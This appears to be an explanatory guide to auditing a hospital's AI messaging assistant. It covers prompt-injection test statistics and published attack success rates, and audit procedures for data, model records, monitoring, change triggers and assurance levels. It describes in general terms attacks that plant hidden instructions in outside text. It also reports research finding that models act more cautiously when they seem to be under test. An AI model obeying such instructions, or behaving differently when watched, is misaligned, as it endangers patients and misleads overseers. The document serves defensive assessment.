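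An assessor can apply the same reasoning when every attack fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1%.

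That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the table shows how a 1% chance per attempt adds up over repeated attempts. To limit an attacker with 100 attempts to a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the chance per attempt would have to be about 0.05%. Assessors would need roughly 5,800 attempts without a success to show this, so the testing is best done with automated tools.

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that *p* stays the same, but neither assumption holds in real attacks. Attackers learn from their failures, so the tenth message may be much better than the first. Some targets are also harder to break than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. With *p* at 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, probably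 because it ignores that some scenarios were easy to break and others very hard. If half of a test's scenarios had a 2% chance per attempt and the other half were impossible, the average would be 1%, but 100 attempts per scenario would break only 43% of all the scenarios.

More seriously, the 3/*n* rule applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a real attacker looks for one that the testers missed. The assessor may also learn little more from two hundred rewordings of one idea than from a single attempt.

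In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas. For several models, successes came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because an attacker had found a strategy that others could reuse. An assessor who stopped after 3,000 attempts would have missed this increase.

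### Results for models released in 2026

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on prompt injection. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes a benchmark that Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks in its contests. Attackers succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most others. The comparison is fairly informative but not exact, because Gray Swan may have tested the rivals with different safeguards.

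A benchmark can change while keeping the same name. According to The Decoder, an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark gave an attack success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. In September, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. By then, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and it handled blocked requests differently. A hospital comparing two suppliers' scores should check that both come from the same version.

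The strength of the attacker matters even more. Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker that improves through practice. Anthropic used it on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, then repeated the test with a version trained for longer on more varied attacks. The last column adds *probes*, safeguards that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

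| Model (reasoning before it answers) | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

An assessor with only the first attacker would have reported that Opus 5 resisted more than 97% of attempts. Both attackers had practised on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage that real attackers rarely have, and Anthropic regards the second test as a stress test rather than a forecast. Even so, the second test shows that the first result could establish little about Opus 5.

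The figures for Fable 5.1 also include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which can respond when a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though these may have been milder, since the filter had let them through. An assessor who didn't know about the substitution would attribute the successful attacks to the wrong model, and one who tested Fable 5.1 alone would miss the weakness that customers face.

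Anthropic also disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier results as coming from tests with the models' reasoning switched off, when it had been on. Reading the test reports would probably not have exposed this, but rerunning the tests and recording the settings might have.

Results for one kind of task don't reliably predict results for another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a coding environment. When the model operated software through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%. The hospital's assistant reads messages and opens records, so a coding result from a supplier is not enough to assess the assistant's resistance to attack.

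### What a pass can mean

In Anthropic's browser test, attackers made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on, and all 1,100 failed. If the attempts were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the chance of success below about 0.3%. If the ten attempts at each scenario were so similar that they should count as one, the limit would be about 2.7%. Neither figure covers an attacker who adapts to Fable 5.1, because Anthropic reused attacks it had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

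A score of zero successful attacks also applies only to the safeguards tested. Opus 5 had earlier scored zero across 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder's headline suggested that it may have solved the problem. Those tests covered Anthropic's own software. In September's test, again no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded with the full safeguards, but 2.1% succeeded without them. The application company uses its model through another firm's platform, so it can't rely on Anthropic's result unless the same safeguards are running there.

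Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence doesn't prove it is robust. An assessor could fairly write that three testers, with a patient's access and a description of the assistant's tools, made 1,200 attempts on version 4 in November and never opened another patient's record. That is more useful to the hospital than "resistant to prompt injection", which leaves out who tried, how hard, and on which version.

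A pass is stronger evidence when the defence doesn't depend on how the model responds to clever wording. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering its actions. If the platform takes the patient's identity from the portal login, the assessor can read the code, test the login, and confirm that no message can change which patient's record opens. When the model chooses the identity instead, the assessor should report that as a weakness even if all 1,200 attacks failed.

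## Testing data, model records, agents and monitoring

An AI assessor can use the ordinary procedures of financial auditing to test controls that have to work all year, and to answer questions that attacks on the assistant can't, such as whether the laboratory had the right to use its training data.

### Four ways to test a control

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Its *Auditing Standard No. 13* (2010), since amended and renumbered *AS 2301*, ranks four procedures for testing controls by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are inquiry (asking people), observation (watching them work), inspection (reading documents and records) and re-performance (carrying out the control again to see whether the result is the same).

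| Procedure | The nurse's check | The laboratory's check on its model files |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask nurses how they review a draft | Ask an engineer how staff verify a file before using it |
| Observation | Sit beside a nurse for a morning | Watch an engineer release a new version |
| Inspection | Read the year's approval records | Read the release records |
| Re-performance | Have a doctor review the same drafts afresh | Verify the file again and compare the results |

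Inquiry alone is never sufficient under the standard. Observation also has a weakness, since a nurse will probably read every word while an assessor is watching.

These procedures can test a control's design or its operation. A control has an effective *design* if it would achieve its purpose when competent people carry it out as prescribed. It has *operating effectiveness* if they did carry it out that way. For example, the hospital's rule that nurses compare each clinical draft with the patient's record is sensibly designed, but it will fail in operation if one nurse has 90 drafts an hour on winter nights. Conversely, nurses might faithfully follow a procedure whose design is flawed because it never shows them the patient's medicines.

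A *walkthrough*, such as following one message from the portal to the reply, is ordinarily enough to test a control's design. Testing whether the control operates requires evidence from the whole period. The PCAOB also warns auditors not to infer that a control works from an absence of errors. If 200 replies were all safe, the model may have written 200 safe drafts that the nurses never read.

Automated controls usually need less testing, provided the company controls changes to its software. If the application holds back a reply marked "clinical" today, and nobody has changed the code, it probably did so all year. But a model that decides which replies are clinical may label two descriptions of the same symptom differently, so the assessor has to test it with many messages.

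### Drawing a sample of models

AIS-04, the AI Controls Matrix's requirement for secure development, covers software from its first requirements to its operation. For a model provider, the Cloud Security Alliance has the auditor interview the developers, read their policies, and obtain a complete inventory of the models they developed or changed during the period under audit. The auditor then selects a representative sample and inspects each model's records, including its threat model (an analysis of who might attack it and how), security scans, repair tickets, and evidence of testing before release.

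Suppose the laboratory changed 24 models during the year and the assessor picks eight at random. If three of the 24 never had a bias assessment, she would miss all three about 28% of the time. Software can compare test dates with release dates for all 24, so she should use the sample for work that requires reading, such as judging the quality of the tests. She should also include the hospital's model even if it isn't drawn at random.

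The Model Security domain adds records that ordinary software doesn't have. Its controls cover scanning model files at every handover, keeping documentation in line with the current model, verifying files, and monitoring performance. With these and the AIS-04 records, the assessor can trace the hospital's model, which the laboratory released on 9 July 2026:

| Record | What the assessor finds | Exception? |
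|---|---|---|
| Training data | The training run used 14 datasets, but the register lists 13 | Yes |
| Privacy assessment | A manager signed it on 2 July | No |
| Bias assessment | A manager signed it on 18 July | Yes |
| Model card, a summary of the model's uses and limits | It describes the previous version | Yes |
| Signature | It is valid for the file now in service | No |

The exception for the outdated model card matters because the application company relies on the card to decide which messages need a nurse. The company may therefore be guarding against the weaknesses of a model it no longer uses.

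### Training data and its licences

A dataset's *provenance* is its history, including where it came from and what people have done to it since. The Cloud Security Alliance has the auditor verify that the laboratory has identified every source, recorded each transformation and tracked versions. The auditor also reviews dataset licences and contracts with data suppliers.

The assessor should start from the settings of the training run, which name the files the software read, and look up each one in the register. Checking only the register's own entries would miss the datasets somebody forgot to enter, which are the risky ones. In the example, the missing dataset is a collection of posts from a medical forum whose terms forbid commercial use.

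The assessor should then read the licences for the other 13. A licence might cover research but not a commercial product, or start a month after training began. Another might require the laboratory to delete the data when the contract ends. Even after deleting the files, the laboratory may not be able to remove what the model learned from them, so the assessor should ask whether it considered this before signing.

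### Signed files and lineage

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash. A *digital signature* uses a secret key to show who vouched for the file. Under MDS-08, companies compare the hashes of saved models at least once a year and whenever a model changes hands. MDS-09 calls for checking the signature each time software loads the model from storage. With only the yearly comparison, a change to a model could go unnoticed for almost a year.

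The assessor can recalculate the hash of the deployed model file and compare it with the one from the release. She can also change one character in a copy and try to load it in a test environment. If the copy loads, the software isn't checking signatures, even if the laboratory has valid ones on file. She should also find out who can edit the stored hashes, because someone able to replace both a model and its hash would leave no mismatch. A valid signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, and the model may already have been unsafe then.

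*Lineage* links a model in service to the code, data and training run that produced it. The assessor might ask which model answered patients on 14 March and trace it back to specific versions of the code and datasets. She should also pick a dataset and ask for every model trained on it, a list the laboratory would need if it discovered real patients' names in the data. A typical failure is a file called "final_v2_fixed" that matches no recorded training run.

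The assessor could in principle re-perform the training. That would be far too expensive for a large model but may be feasible for a small one, such as a model that sorts messages.

### Privacy and bias assessments

Under AIS-04, the auditor confirms that each sampled model had privacy and bias assessments before release. In the example, the manager signed the bias assessment nine days after release. The laboratory might reply that its staff had finished the tests in June and only the signature was late. Dated test results would show whether this was true. Tests run after 9 July could not have influenced the decision to release.

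The assessor must also judge whether the tests suited the model. The Cloud Security Alliance wants privacy assessments to consider *memorisation*, in which a model repeats personal details from its training data. To test for this, the assessor could give the model the first half of each of 100 training passages that contain such details and count how many it completes.

Bias is harder to measure here than in hiring because the assistant doesn't accept or reject anyone, so there are no selection rates to compare. The assessor could instead write 50 questions about symptoms in fluent English, then reword them as someone still learning English might. A doctor would grade the replies without seeing how the questions were worded. If the assistant recognises an emergency less often in the second set, some patients are getting worse care. The laboratory's own assessment may well have missed this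 because the laboratory doesn't know how the application company instructs the model, so the application company should run this test as well.

### Drift and quality monitoring

*Drift* is a change over time in the messages a system receives or in how well it handles them. It can happen even when nobody changes the model. For example, the hospital might open a fertility clinic whose patients ask about drugs that weren't in the tests.

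MDS-10 requires continuous monitoring of a model's performance. The Cloud Security Alliance has the auditor look for suitable measures, a normal level for each, limits that trigger an alert, and a process for investigating. Suppose nurses normally rewrite 12% of clinical drafts, the application company has set an alert at 20%, and the figure reached 26% in August. The assessor should check how that alert was investigated and resolved. It would be a bad sign if nobody opened it, and worse if somebody raised the limit to 30% the next morning without giving a reason.

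If the monitoring system has raised no alerts all year, the assessor should also test whether it works. She can feed a copy of it a batch of deliberately bad results and see whether it raises an alert. She should be just as suspicious of a falling rewrite rate, which may mean that the drafts have improved or that tired nurses have stopped reading them.

### Logs and permissions

The Cloud Security Alliance expects log entries to identify the event, the time, who or what caused it, and the model version. An assessor can't detect missing entries from the log alone, so she needs a second source to compare it with. The hospital's record system keeps its own list of every record the assistant opens. If that list shows 4,112 openings for one week and the platform's log shows 4,097, the 15 missing entries are a finding, even if all 15 openings were harmless.

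The assessor should check that the clocks behind different logs agree. If the application's log records a nurse approving a reply at 10:02:14 and the portal's log records the reply going out at 10:02:09, either the reply went out before she approved it or the clocks disagree. The assessor should also check whether the people who run the assistant can edit or delete its log.

Two logging controls in the matrix are hard for hospitals to reconcile. LOG-15 calls for logging the content of everything users send to a model, while LOG-08 calls for ways to remove sensitive data from logs. If a hospital removes patients' questions, nobody can later check whether the answers were right. It could keep the full text encrypted in its own systems, accessible to very few people, and have its suppliers keep only the redacted version.

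Assessors can also use logs to find permissions that an agent doesn't need. HITRUST calls for organisations to restrict access to a model in service, including access through agents and plugins, and to review that access periodically. For such a review, the assessor could compare the assistant's permissions with its logged actions. If it has permission to delete appointments but hasn't deleted one in 12 months, the hospital can probably withdraw that permission.

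When there are several agents, the Cloud Security Alliance has the platform company's auditor check the rules for passing messages and sharing memory between them. Otherwise, a billing agent with no access to medical records could get a diagnosis by requesting it from the message assistant.

### Sixty approved replies

GRC-15, the matrix's control for human supervision, has six audit steps for customers such as the hospital. The Cloud Security Alliance asks the auditor to check that the hospital has defined its supervision procedures, put them into practice, measured how well they work and reviewed them. None of the steps explicitly requires the auditor to repeat the nurse's check.

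Financial auditors have the same problem when managers sign off on accounts. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns that verifying a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness". The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents accounting firms, repeats the warning and says auditors typically look for evidence of how the reviewer found and investigated anything unusual.

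Suppose nurses approved 12,000 clinical replies last year. The assessor draws 60 at random and mixes in 20 drafts that nurses discarded, so that the doctor who rechecks them can't assume that every one passed. The doctor sees the patient's message, the draft, and the record as it stood that day. Among the 60 approved replies, she finds three that the nurses should have stopped:

- One told a patient with high blood pressure that a decongestant was safe.
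- One gave a dose that the hospital had since lowered.
- One told a patient with a tight chest to mention it at next month's appointment.

The estimated error rate is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. Because the sample is small, the assessor should also report a *confidence interval*, a range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. The usual textbook formula for a 95% interval is:

> *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

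With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 60, the formula gives −0.5% to 10.5%, but an error rate can't be negative. The formula works poorly when errors are few. A more reliable method is to rule out true rates that would make the result surprising. A sample of 60 would contain three or fewer bad replies only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 13.9%, and three or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 1.0%. The 95% interval is therefore 1.0% to 13.9%, or between about 125 and 1,670 bad replies in the year.

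All three replies need correcting, however wide the interval is. But if the contract allowed an error rate of 2%, the assessor could not confidently conclude that the hospital had exceeded it, because a true rate of 2% would produce three or more bad replies in about 12% of samples this size. If the assessor found 30 bad replies in a sample of 600, the estimate would still be 5%, but the interval would narrow to roughly 3% to 7%.

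An assessor who inspected only the approval records would have found no exceptions. The records for all 60 replies, including the three bad ones, showed a qualified nurse's name and an approval time earlier than the sending time.

More detailed records would help explain the errors. Suppose the drafts about the decongestant and the tight chest were each on a nurse's screen for four seconds, and the one with the wrong dose for two minutes. The nurses probably didn't read the first two, so the hospital should look at their workload. The third nurse may have read carefully, but from a screen that still listed the old dose. In that case the application company needs to fix the screen, because telling nurses to be more careful wouldn't help.

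The 5% figure also doesn't measure how good the nurses are at catching errors, because that depends on how many bad drafts they received. Two hospitals could have the same rate for very different reasons:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad drafts | 60 | 300 |
| Bad drafts that nurses stopped | 10 | 263 |
| Bad replies among those approved | 50 of 990 (5%) | 37 of 737 (5%) |
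| Share of bad drafts stopped | 17% | 88% |

Hospital A has a fairly good model, but its check on the model's drafts hardly works. Hospital B has attentive nurses, but its model is poor enough that the hospital should probably switch off the assistant. To tell the two apart, an assessor needs to sample the model's original drafts, including those that nurses later edited or discarded.

### Whether audits reward paperwork

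Many of these tests start with documents, and a company can write excellent documents about poor work. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) describes a similar problem in audits of the software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence. The audit reports often described the test samples vaguely and left out data that outsiders would need to verify the claims. This is partly because the relevant standard requires laboratories to document their audits but does not require the documents to be useful to outsiders.

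AI companies may have the opposite problem, too little paperwork. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) identifies incomplete development records and a lack of effective logging as significant obstacles to audits, and notes that documentation rules are less clear and less strictly enforced for AI than in sectors such as healthcare. The hospital's assessor could easily find years of careful nursing notes but no way to trace the model to its training data.

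There is little evidence yet on how often tests like these find faults in AI systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the research on audits of whole AI systems and found that more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. Most lacked an external, independent auditor. Reports on completed assessments often omit how the assessors did them. An expert interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) attributed some of these omissions to lack of time, and some to a belief that the technical details are proof enough of quality.

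The objection is a good reason not to accept a document as proof of the work it describes, but assessors still need records because they can't watch work a nurse did last March. Even the 60-reply test depended on stored messages, drafts and patient records. If the suppliers deleted all text after 30 days and the hospital kept no copy, an assessor who arrived in November could recheck only the past month's replies.

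A log entry that software makes when a nurse clicks "approve" also deserves more trust than a summary that a manager writes for the auditor, because the log entry is harder to alter afterwards. The PCAOB advises auditors to be somewhat unpredictable, for instance by varying their timing or arriving unannounced. The assessor could therefore name her eight models on the morning she wants their files. If the laboratory takes three weeks to produce the bias assessments, and all eight date from that period, its staff probably wrote them for the audit.

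## How often to audit and what changes call for a new assessment

An assessor can use stored records to check how the hospital's assistant worked last March, but not how a version released next month will work. The hospital's contract requires an independent assessment every year. The application company could meet that requirement with several kinds of audit, some of which cover far more of the year than others.

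### What "annual" can mean

A type 1 SOC 2 report covers a single date, while a type 2 report covers a period. If the application company gets a type 1 report every 30 June, it has an annual audit, but the reports don't cover the other 364 days of the year.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is valid for three years, with a shorter *surveillance visit* in each year between full audits. StartISO's *Module 5* gives a timeline in which a company certified in May 2025 has visits 10 and 22 months later and a full audit in April 2028. A visit may cover only part of the management system, so the hospital should ask what the most recent visit covered.

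A yearly audit can also test some controls in rotation. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, does this on its older route, Rev5. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to examine a core list of controls every year, all the others at least once every three years, and any control that failed last time. FedRAMP recommends testing every control each year, but if a provider does only the minimum, a control outside the core list could go untested for almost three years.

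Software can check a service's settings every few days. People often call this continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous verification for their highest level of assurance. FedRAMP (2026) prefers "persistently" for checks that repeat in cycles with gaps between them, and notes that federal security policies have historically misused "continuous".

### Why a year may be too long

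Models can change several times between audits. Suppose the laboratory releases a new version at the start of months 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the platform switches to each one immediately. If the assessor tests the assistant in month 3, she tests the month-2 version, which patients use for two months of the year. The four later versions go untested that year, as does the month-0 version unless she can still get a copy. If she takes six weeks to write her report, the hospital will receive it after the platform has switched to the next version.

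One round of testing usually covers only the version in service at the time, so choosing a different month wouldn't help. If a system goes through six versions in a year, even four rounds would miss at least two of them.

Drift can also make the assistant worse between audits. For example, if a manufacturer recalls a blood pressure tablet in August, advice to take it, which was correct in the spring, becomes dangerous.

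A third problem is that attacks improve. If an assessor had used the weaker of Anthropic's two automated attackers in March, the reassuring result would have been out of date as soon as real attackers matched the stronger one.

More frequent testing may still miss some faults, because a model can behave differently when it seems to be under test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, therefore wants auditors to sample what a model does when it has no sign of being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce,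 objects that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. The hospital needs to test with both real and invented messages, since a sample of real ones would show how the assistant treats patients today, and invented ones can test an attack that nobody has tried yet.

### What a yearly audit does well

These are strong reasons not to rely on a yearly test of the assistant's behaviour, but they apply much less to yearly audits of other controls. A new model release from the laboratory doesn't change the hospital's procedure for closing the accounts of departing staff or the licences for data the laboratory has already used.

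Some controls also take time to produce evidence. If managers review access to the assistant every quarter, a yearly audit has four reviews to examine, while a monthly audit would usually have none. A yearly audit also covers the winter, when nurses are busiest and most likely to approve drafts unread.

Yearly reports are also easier to compare. If two vendors' reports cover the same 12 months, the hospital can see which vendor had more exceptions. That is harder if one vendor orders an audit after every release and the other orders one every spring.

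The most obvious argument against auditing every version is cost. If a full audit costs $60,000, auditing all six versions would cost $360,000, which the application company would probably pass on to its customers. It would also take too long. Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents, says on its *AIUC-1 Certification* page that one AI certification typically takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks. With a new version every two months, the slower audits would still be unfinished when the next version arrived.

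### Control A&A-03

Control A&A-03 of the AI Controls Matrix calls for independent assessments that follow a risk-based plan and also happen "in response to significant changes or emerging risks". The Cloud Security Alliance's implementation guidance has providers list their AI risks, rank them by likelihood and impact, and use the ranking to decide how often to assess each system. Systems that handle sensitive data, make decisions autonomously or face the public take priority. The hospital's assistant does all three. A tool that only picks an answer from a list of opening hours meets only the last of these criteria, so it could reasonably wait longer.

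The Cloud Security Alliance names several triggers for an assessment outside the schedule:

| Trigger | Example in the hospital's service |
|---|---|
| A new model | The platform switches to the laboratory's next version |
| Retraining | The laboratory trains the same model on newer medical texts |
| A shift in use | The hospital lets the assistant answer questions about children |
| A security incident | A patient receives the date of a neighbour's scan |
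| A new rule | A state restricts medical advice from AI systems |

The control has no deadline for these extra assessments, and the provider decides which changes are significant. The Cloud Security Alliance has a model provider's auditor examine whether company policy specifies triggers, but a laboratory could write a policy whose triggers hardly ever occur. Under A&A-02, the yearly audit should include material changes, and the only example given is a new model architecture. That example sets a high threshold, because a laboratory can retrain a model without changing its architecture, and the retrained model can give very different medical advice.

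An auditor can get around this by starting from the year's releases instead of the policy. Under AIS-05, the laboratory should have a document for each version describing what changed since the previous version. The auditor can list these changes, mark the ones that led to an assessment, and ask who decided that the others didn't need one.

### What counts as a material change

A *material change* is one large enough that earlier audit results may no longer hold. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes a standard for AI agents, proposed a more detailed definition in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That definition covers any change "reasonably capable of altering" a system's risks, the effectiveness of a control, the limits within which the system may operate,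 or an earlier audit conclusion. FedRAMP defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy, a definition it takes from the standards agency NIST.

A small model update probably won't make the assistant's advice worse, but it could, so it would count under AIUC's definition. It might not count under FedRAMP's, both because the harm is unlikely and because worse advice might not be a security or privacy matter.

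AIUC's lower threshold would be unworkable if every material change required a full audit. AIUC therefore recommends a *targeted reassessment* of only the affected controls, as long as the company can demonstrate that the rest are unaffected. Four changes to the hospital's assistant show how difficult that can be to demonstrate.

A silent model update, in which the laboratory replaces its model but keeps the same name and tells nobody, is a material change because any conclusion about the assistant's advice concerned the old model. The tests of staff accounts still hold. Nobody outside the laboratory knows that a reassessment is due. Even when the update is announced, the notice may come late. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) treats adding a model to an approved AI service as an "adaptive" change if it exposes no federal data to new services, and lets the provider tell customers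 up to 10 business days after finishing. That is reasonable for an agency concerned about where its data goes, but a hospital concerned about medical advice could be using the new model for up to two weeks before it is told.

Even a stylistic edit to the system prompt, the assistant's standing instructions, can affect safety. If the application company adds one line telling the assistant to keep replies under 60 words, the model may drop the sentence that tells patients when to call an ambulance. Fixing a spelling mistake in the same instructions is almost certainly immaterial. Since it is hard to predict which edits matter, the company should run a short test after each one.

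Suppose the assistant gains a tool that looks up bus times to the hospital. The tool doesn't open medical records, but it brings text from an outside website into the model, and an attacker who can edit that website could hide instructions there. The assessor should repeat the prompt injection tests but probably doesn't need to repeat the tests of drug advice. A tool for cancelling appointments would need more testing, because it makes a new kind of harm possible.

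A new patient group can call for a new assessment. Suppose the hospital opens a children's clinic, and parents start writing from their own accounts. No software has changed, so the suppliers may never find out. But the contract says that replies may use only the sender's record, and the assistant now needs the child's. Before an assessor can test anything, the hospital has to decide which adults may see which children's records, and what a parent may see about a 15-year-old.

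Ten edits to the instructions might each look trivial compared with the previous version but together produce a very different assistant. The company should therefore compare each new version with the last one an assessor examined.

### Change notices and regression tests

The hospital's contract could require notice of changes. For example, the application company might have to announce a new model, prompt or tool 10 working days ahead, describe what is different, and keep the old version available for 30 days. The company can promise this only if its own suppliers give it notice too. FedRAMP lets providers make urgent changes first and give notice afterwards, and the hospital should allow the same. Otherwise the laboratory might have to leave a known weakness open for two weeks.

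The notice gives the hospital time to run a *regression test*, which repeats a fixed set of cases to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The set could contain 300 messages from the last audit, including ones involving shared phones, emergencies and hidden instructions. If each test costs $2,000, six tests and one full audit would cost $72,000, a fifth of the price of six full audits. Every version would get at least some testing.

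Two versions can have the same total score but fail different cases. Suppose the audited version and the new version each fail 12 of the 300 cases, but only five of those failures are the same. The new version has fixed seven faults and introduced seven others. If, in one of the new failures, the system tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday, the hospital should refuse the update. Some differences will be due to chance, because a model can answer the same message differently on different days. Running the old version twice would show how much variation is normal.

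Regression tests also help detect unannounced updates. The hospital could send 50 of the cases every week and ask the application company for an explanation if the number of safe answers suddenly drops.

These tests find only the kinds of fault someone has already thought of, and a supplier that knows the test cases can tune its product to pass them. The hospital should keep the cases private and replace some of them each time. It would still need an assessor to look for new attacks.

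### AIUC-1 and FedRAMP 20x

Two existing schemes add checks between yearly audits, but they check different things:

| | AIUC-1 | FedRAMP 20x, Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies | AI agents | Cloud services for federal agencies |
| Full outside assessment | Certificate lasts 12 months | Every year |
| Checks in between | Technical tests at least every 3 months | Automated checks at least every 3 days |
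| Who runs those checks | AIUC | The provider |

According to AIUC, accredited outside auditors assess a company's controls under its AIUC-1 standard, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests, then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Fin says a certificate remains valid only if the tests take place at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains that the tests include attempts to make an agent take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. Tests like these could show whether the assistant obeys hidden instructions in a patient's message.

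The standard also changes every quarter, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells AIUC-1 audits. This should help the tests keep up with new attacks, but certificates from January and October may reflect different requirements.

Before the tests, AIUC's team helps the client close any gaps, according to Schellman, which also sells the audits. AIUC may therefore test fixes that it helped design. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports critics' complaint that the same company writes the standard, tests, certifies and earns money from the insurance. The insurance may help, since an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to look for them. Mindgard also reports that Ben Mann, a founder of Anthropic, was among AIUC's early investors, which a buyer should know if the agent runs on an Anthropic model. AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns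 that relying on a few assurance providers can create false confidence in many places at once, a warning that applies to AIUC too.

FedRAMP 20x, the government's replacement for Rev5, opened widely in June 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Its classes run from A to D, with D giving the most assurance. From 7 December 2026, FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires Class B providers to check their computer systems at least every seven days and Class C providers at least every three. Both must check staff, policies and other non-computer matters every three months. Class C providers also keep up to a year of daily results, under FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026). Every quarter, providers report incidents and major changes to the agencies that use their services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules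 for 2026* (2026).

An independent assessor must still cover all of the programme's security indicators in a yearly audit, and FedRAMP tells assessors to examine the actual measures, not just documents or screenshots. Part of the assessor's job is to find out whether the provider's automated checks can be trusted, since the provider runs them on itself. FedRAMP is a public programme and does not sell audits, but providers normally hire an assessor from its list, and those firms may sell advice to other clients.

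Frequent checks of this kind are much better at catching changed settings than bad answers. FedRAMP uses "drift" to mean a departure from the assessed state, such as a new permission or a different piece of software, so a change in what patients ask about would not count. If the platform company were certified at Class C, it could confirm every three days that the assistant still had no permission to cancel scans, but it might never notice that the newest model had started telling patients with chest pain to wait.

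The hospital can use parts of both schemes without joining either. It could ask the platform company to check the assistant's permissions every three days and alert it when one changes. It could also pay an outside tester to attack the assistant every quarter. If the laboratory announces its release dates, the tester should come just after a release, when most of the new version's two months in use are still ahead.

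## Access, evidence and the level of assurance a report gives

A report's *assurance level* is how much confidence its conclusion deserves, given the access and work behind it. If a tester spends two days attacking a hospital's AI assistant, an assessor spends two months on its records, and both report no serious faults, the hospital has good reason to trust the assessor's conclusion more. A report with a high assurance level can still contain bad news, since an assessor can be almost certain that a control failed.

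### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants give two levels of assurance. To give *reasonable assurance*, an accountant does enough work to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then states positively that, in her opinion, the controls worked in all material respects. "Material" means important enough to affect a reader's decisions. To give *limited assurance*, she does less work, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and states only that nothing came to her attention to suggest the controls had failed. American accountants call a limited-assurance job a review and a reasonable-assurance job an examination, which is the kind that produces a SOC 2 report.

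For limited assurance about the nurse's check, the assessor might interview the head nurse, compare the number of approvals with the number of clinical replies each month, and follow up on anything odd. For reasonable assurance, she would also have a doctor recheck a sample of replies. With only the limited-assurance work, she would probably have missed the three bad replies in the doctor's sample of 60, because every reply had its approval.

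Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and accountants don't attach a percentage to it. A report can give reasonable assurance about something that hardly matters, so a hospital might prefer limited assurance about the assistant's medical advice to reasonable assurance about its password rules. An assessor can give different levels for different subjects in one report, provided readers can tell which level applies to each subject.

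Many reports on AI systems give neither reasonable nor limited assurance. If a hospital hires someone to send 300 listed messages to its AI assistant and write down the replies, accountants would call this *agreed-upon procedures*. The tester reports the results, and the hospital draws its own conclusion. This is cheap and often useful, but a vendor shouldn't describe it as an opinion that the assistant is safe.

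### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor examines, and on what basis | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | A starting point for frontier AI generally |
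| AAL-2 | More of the company's risks, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The next step for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Early pilots |
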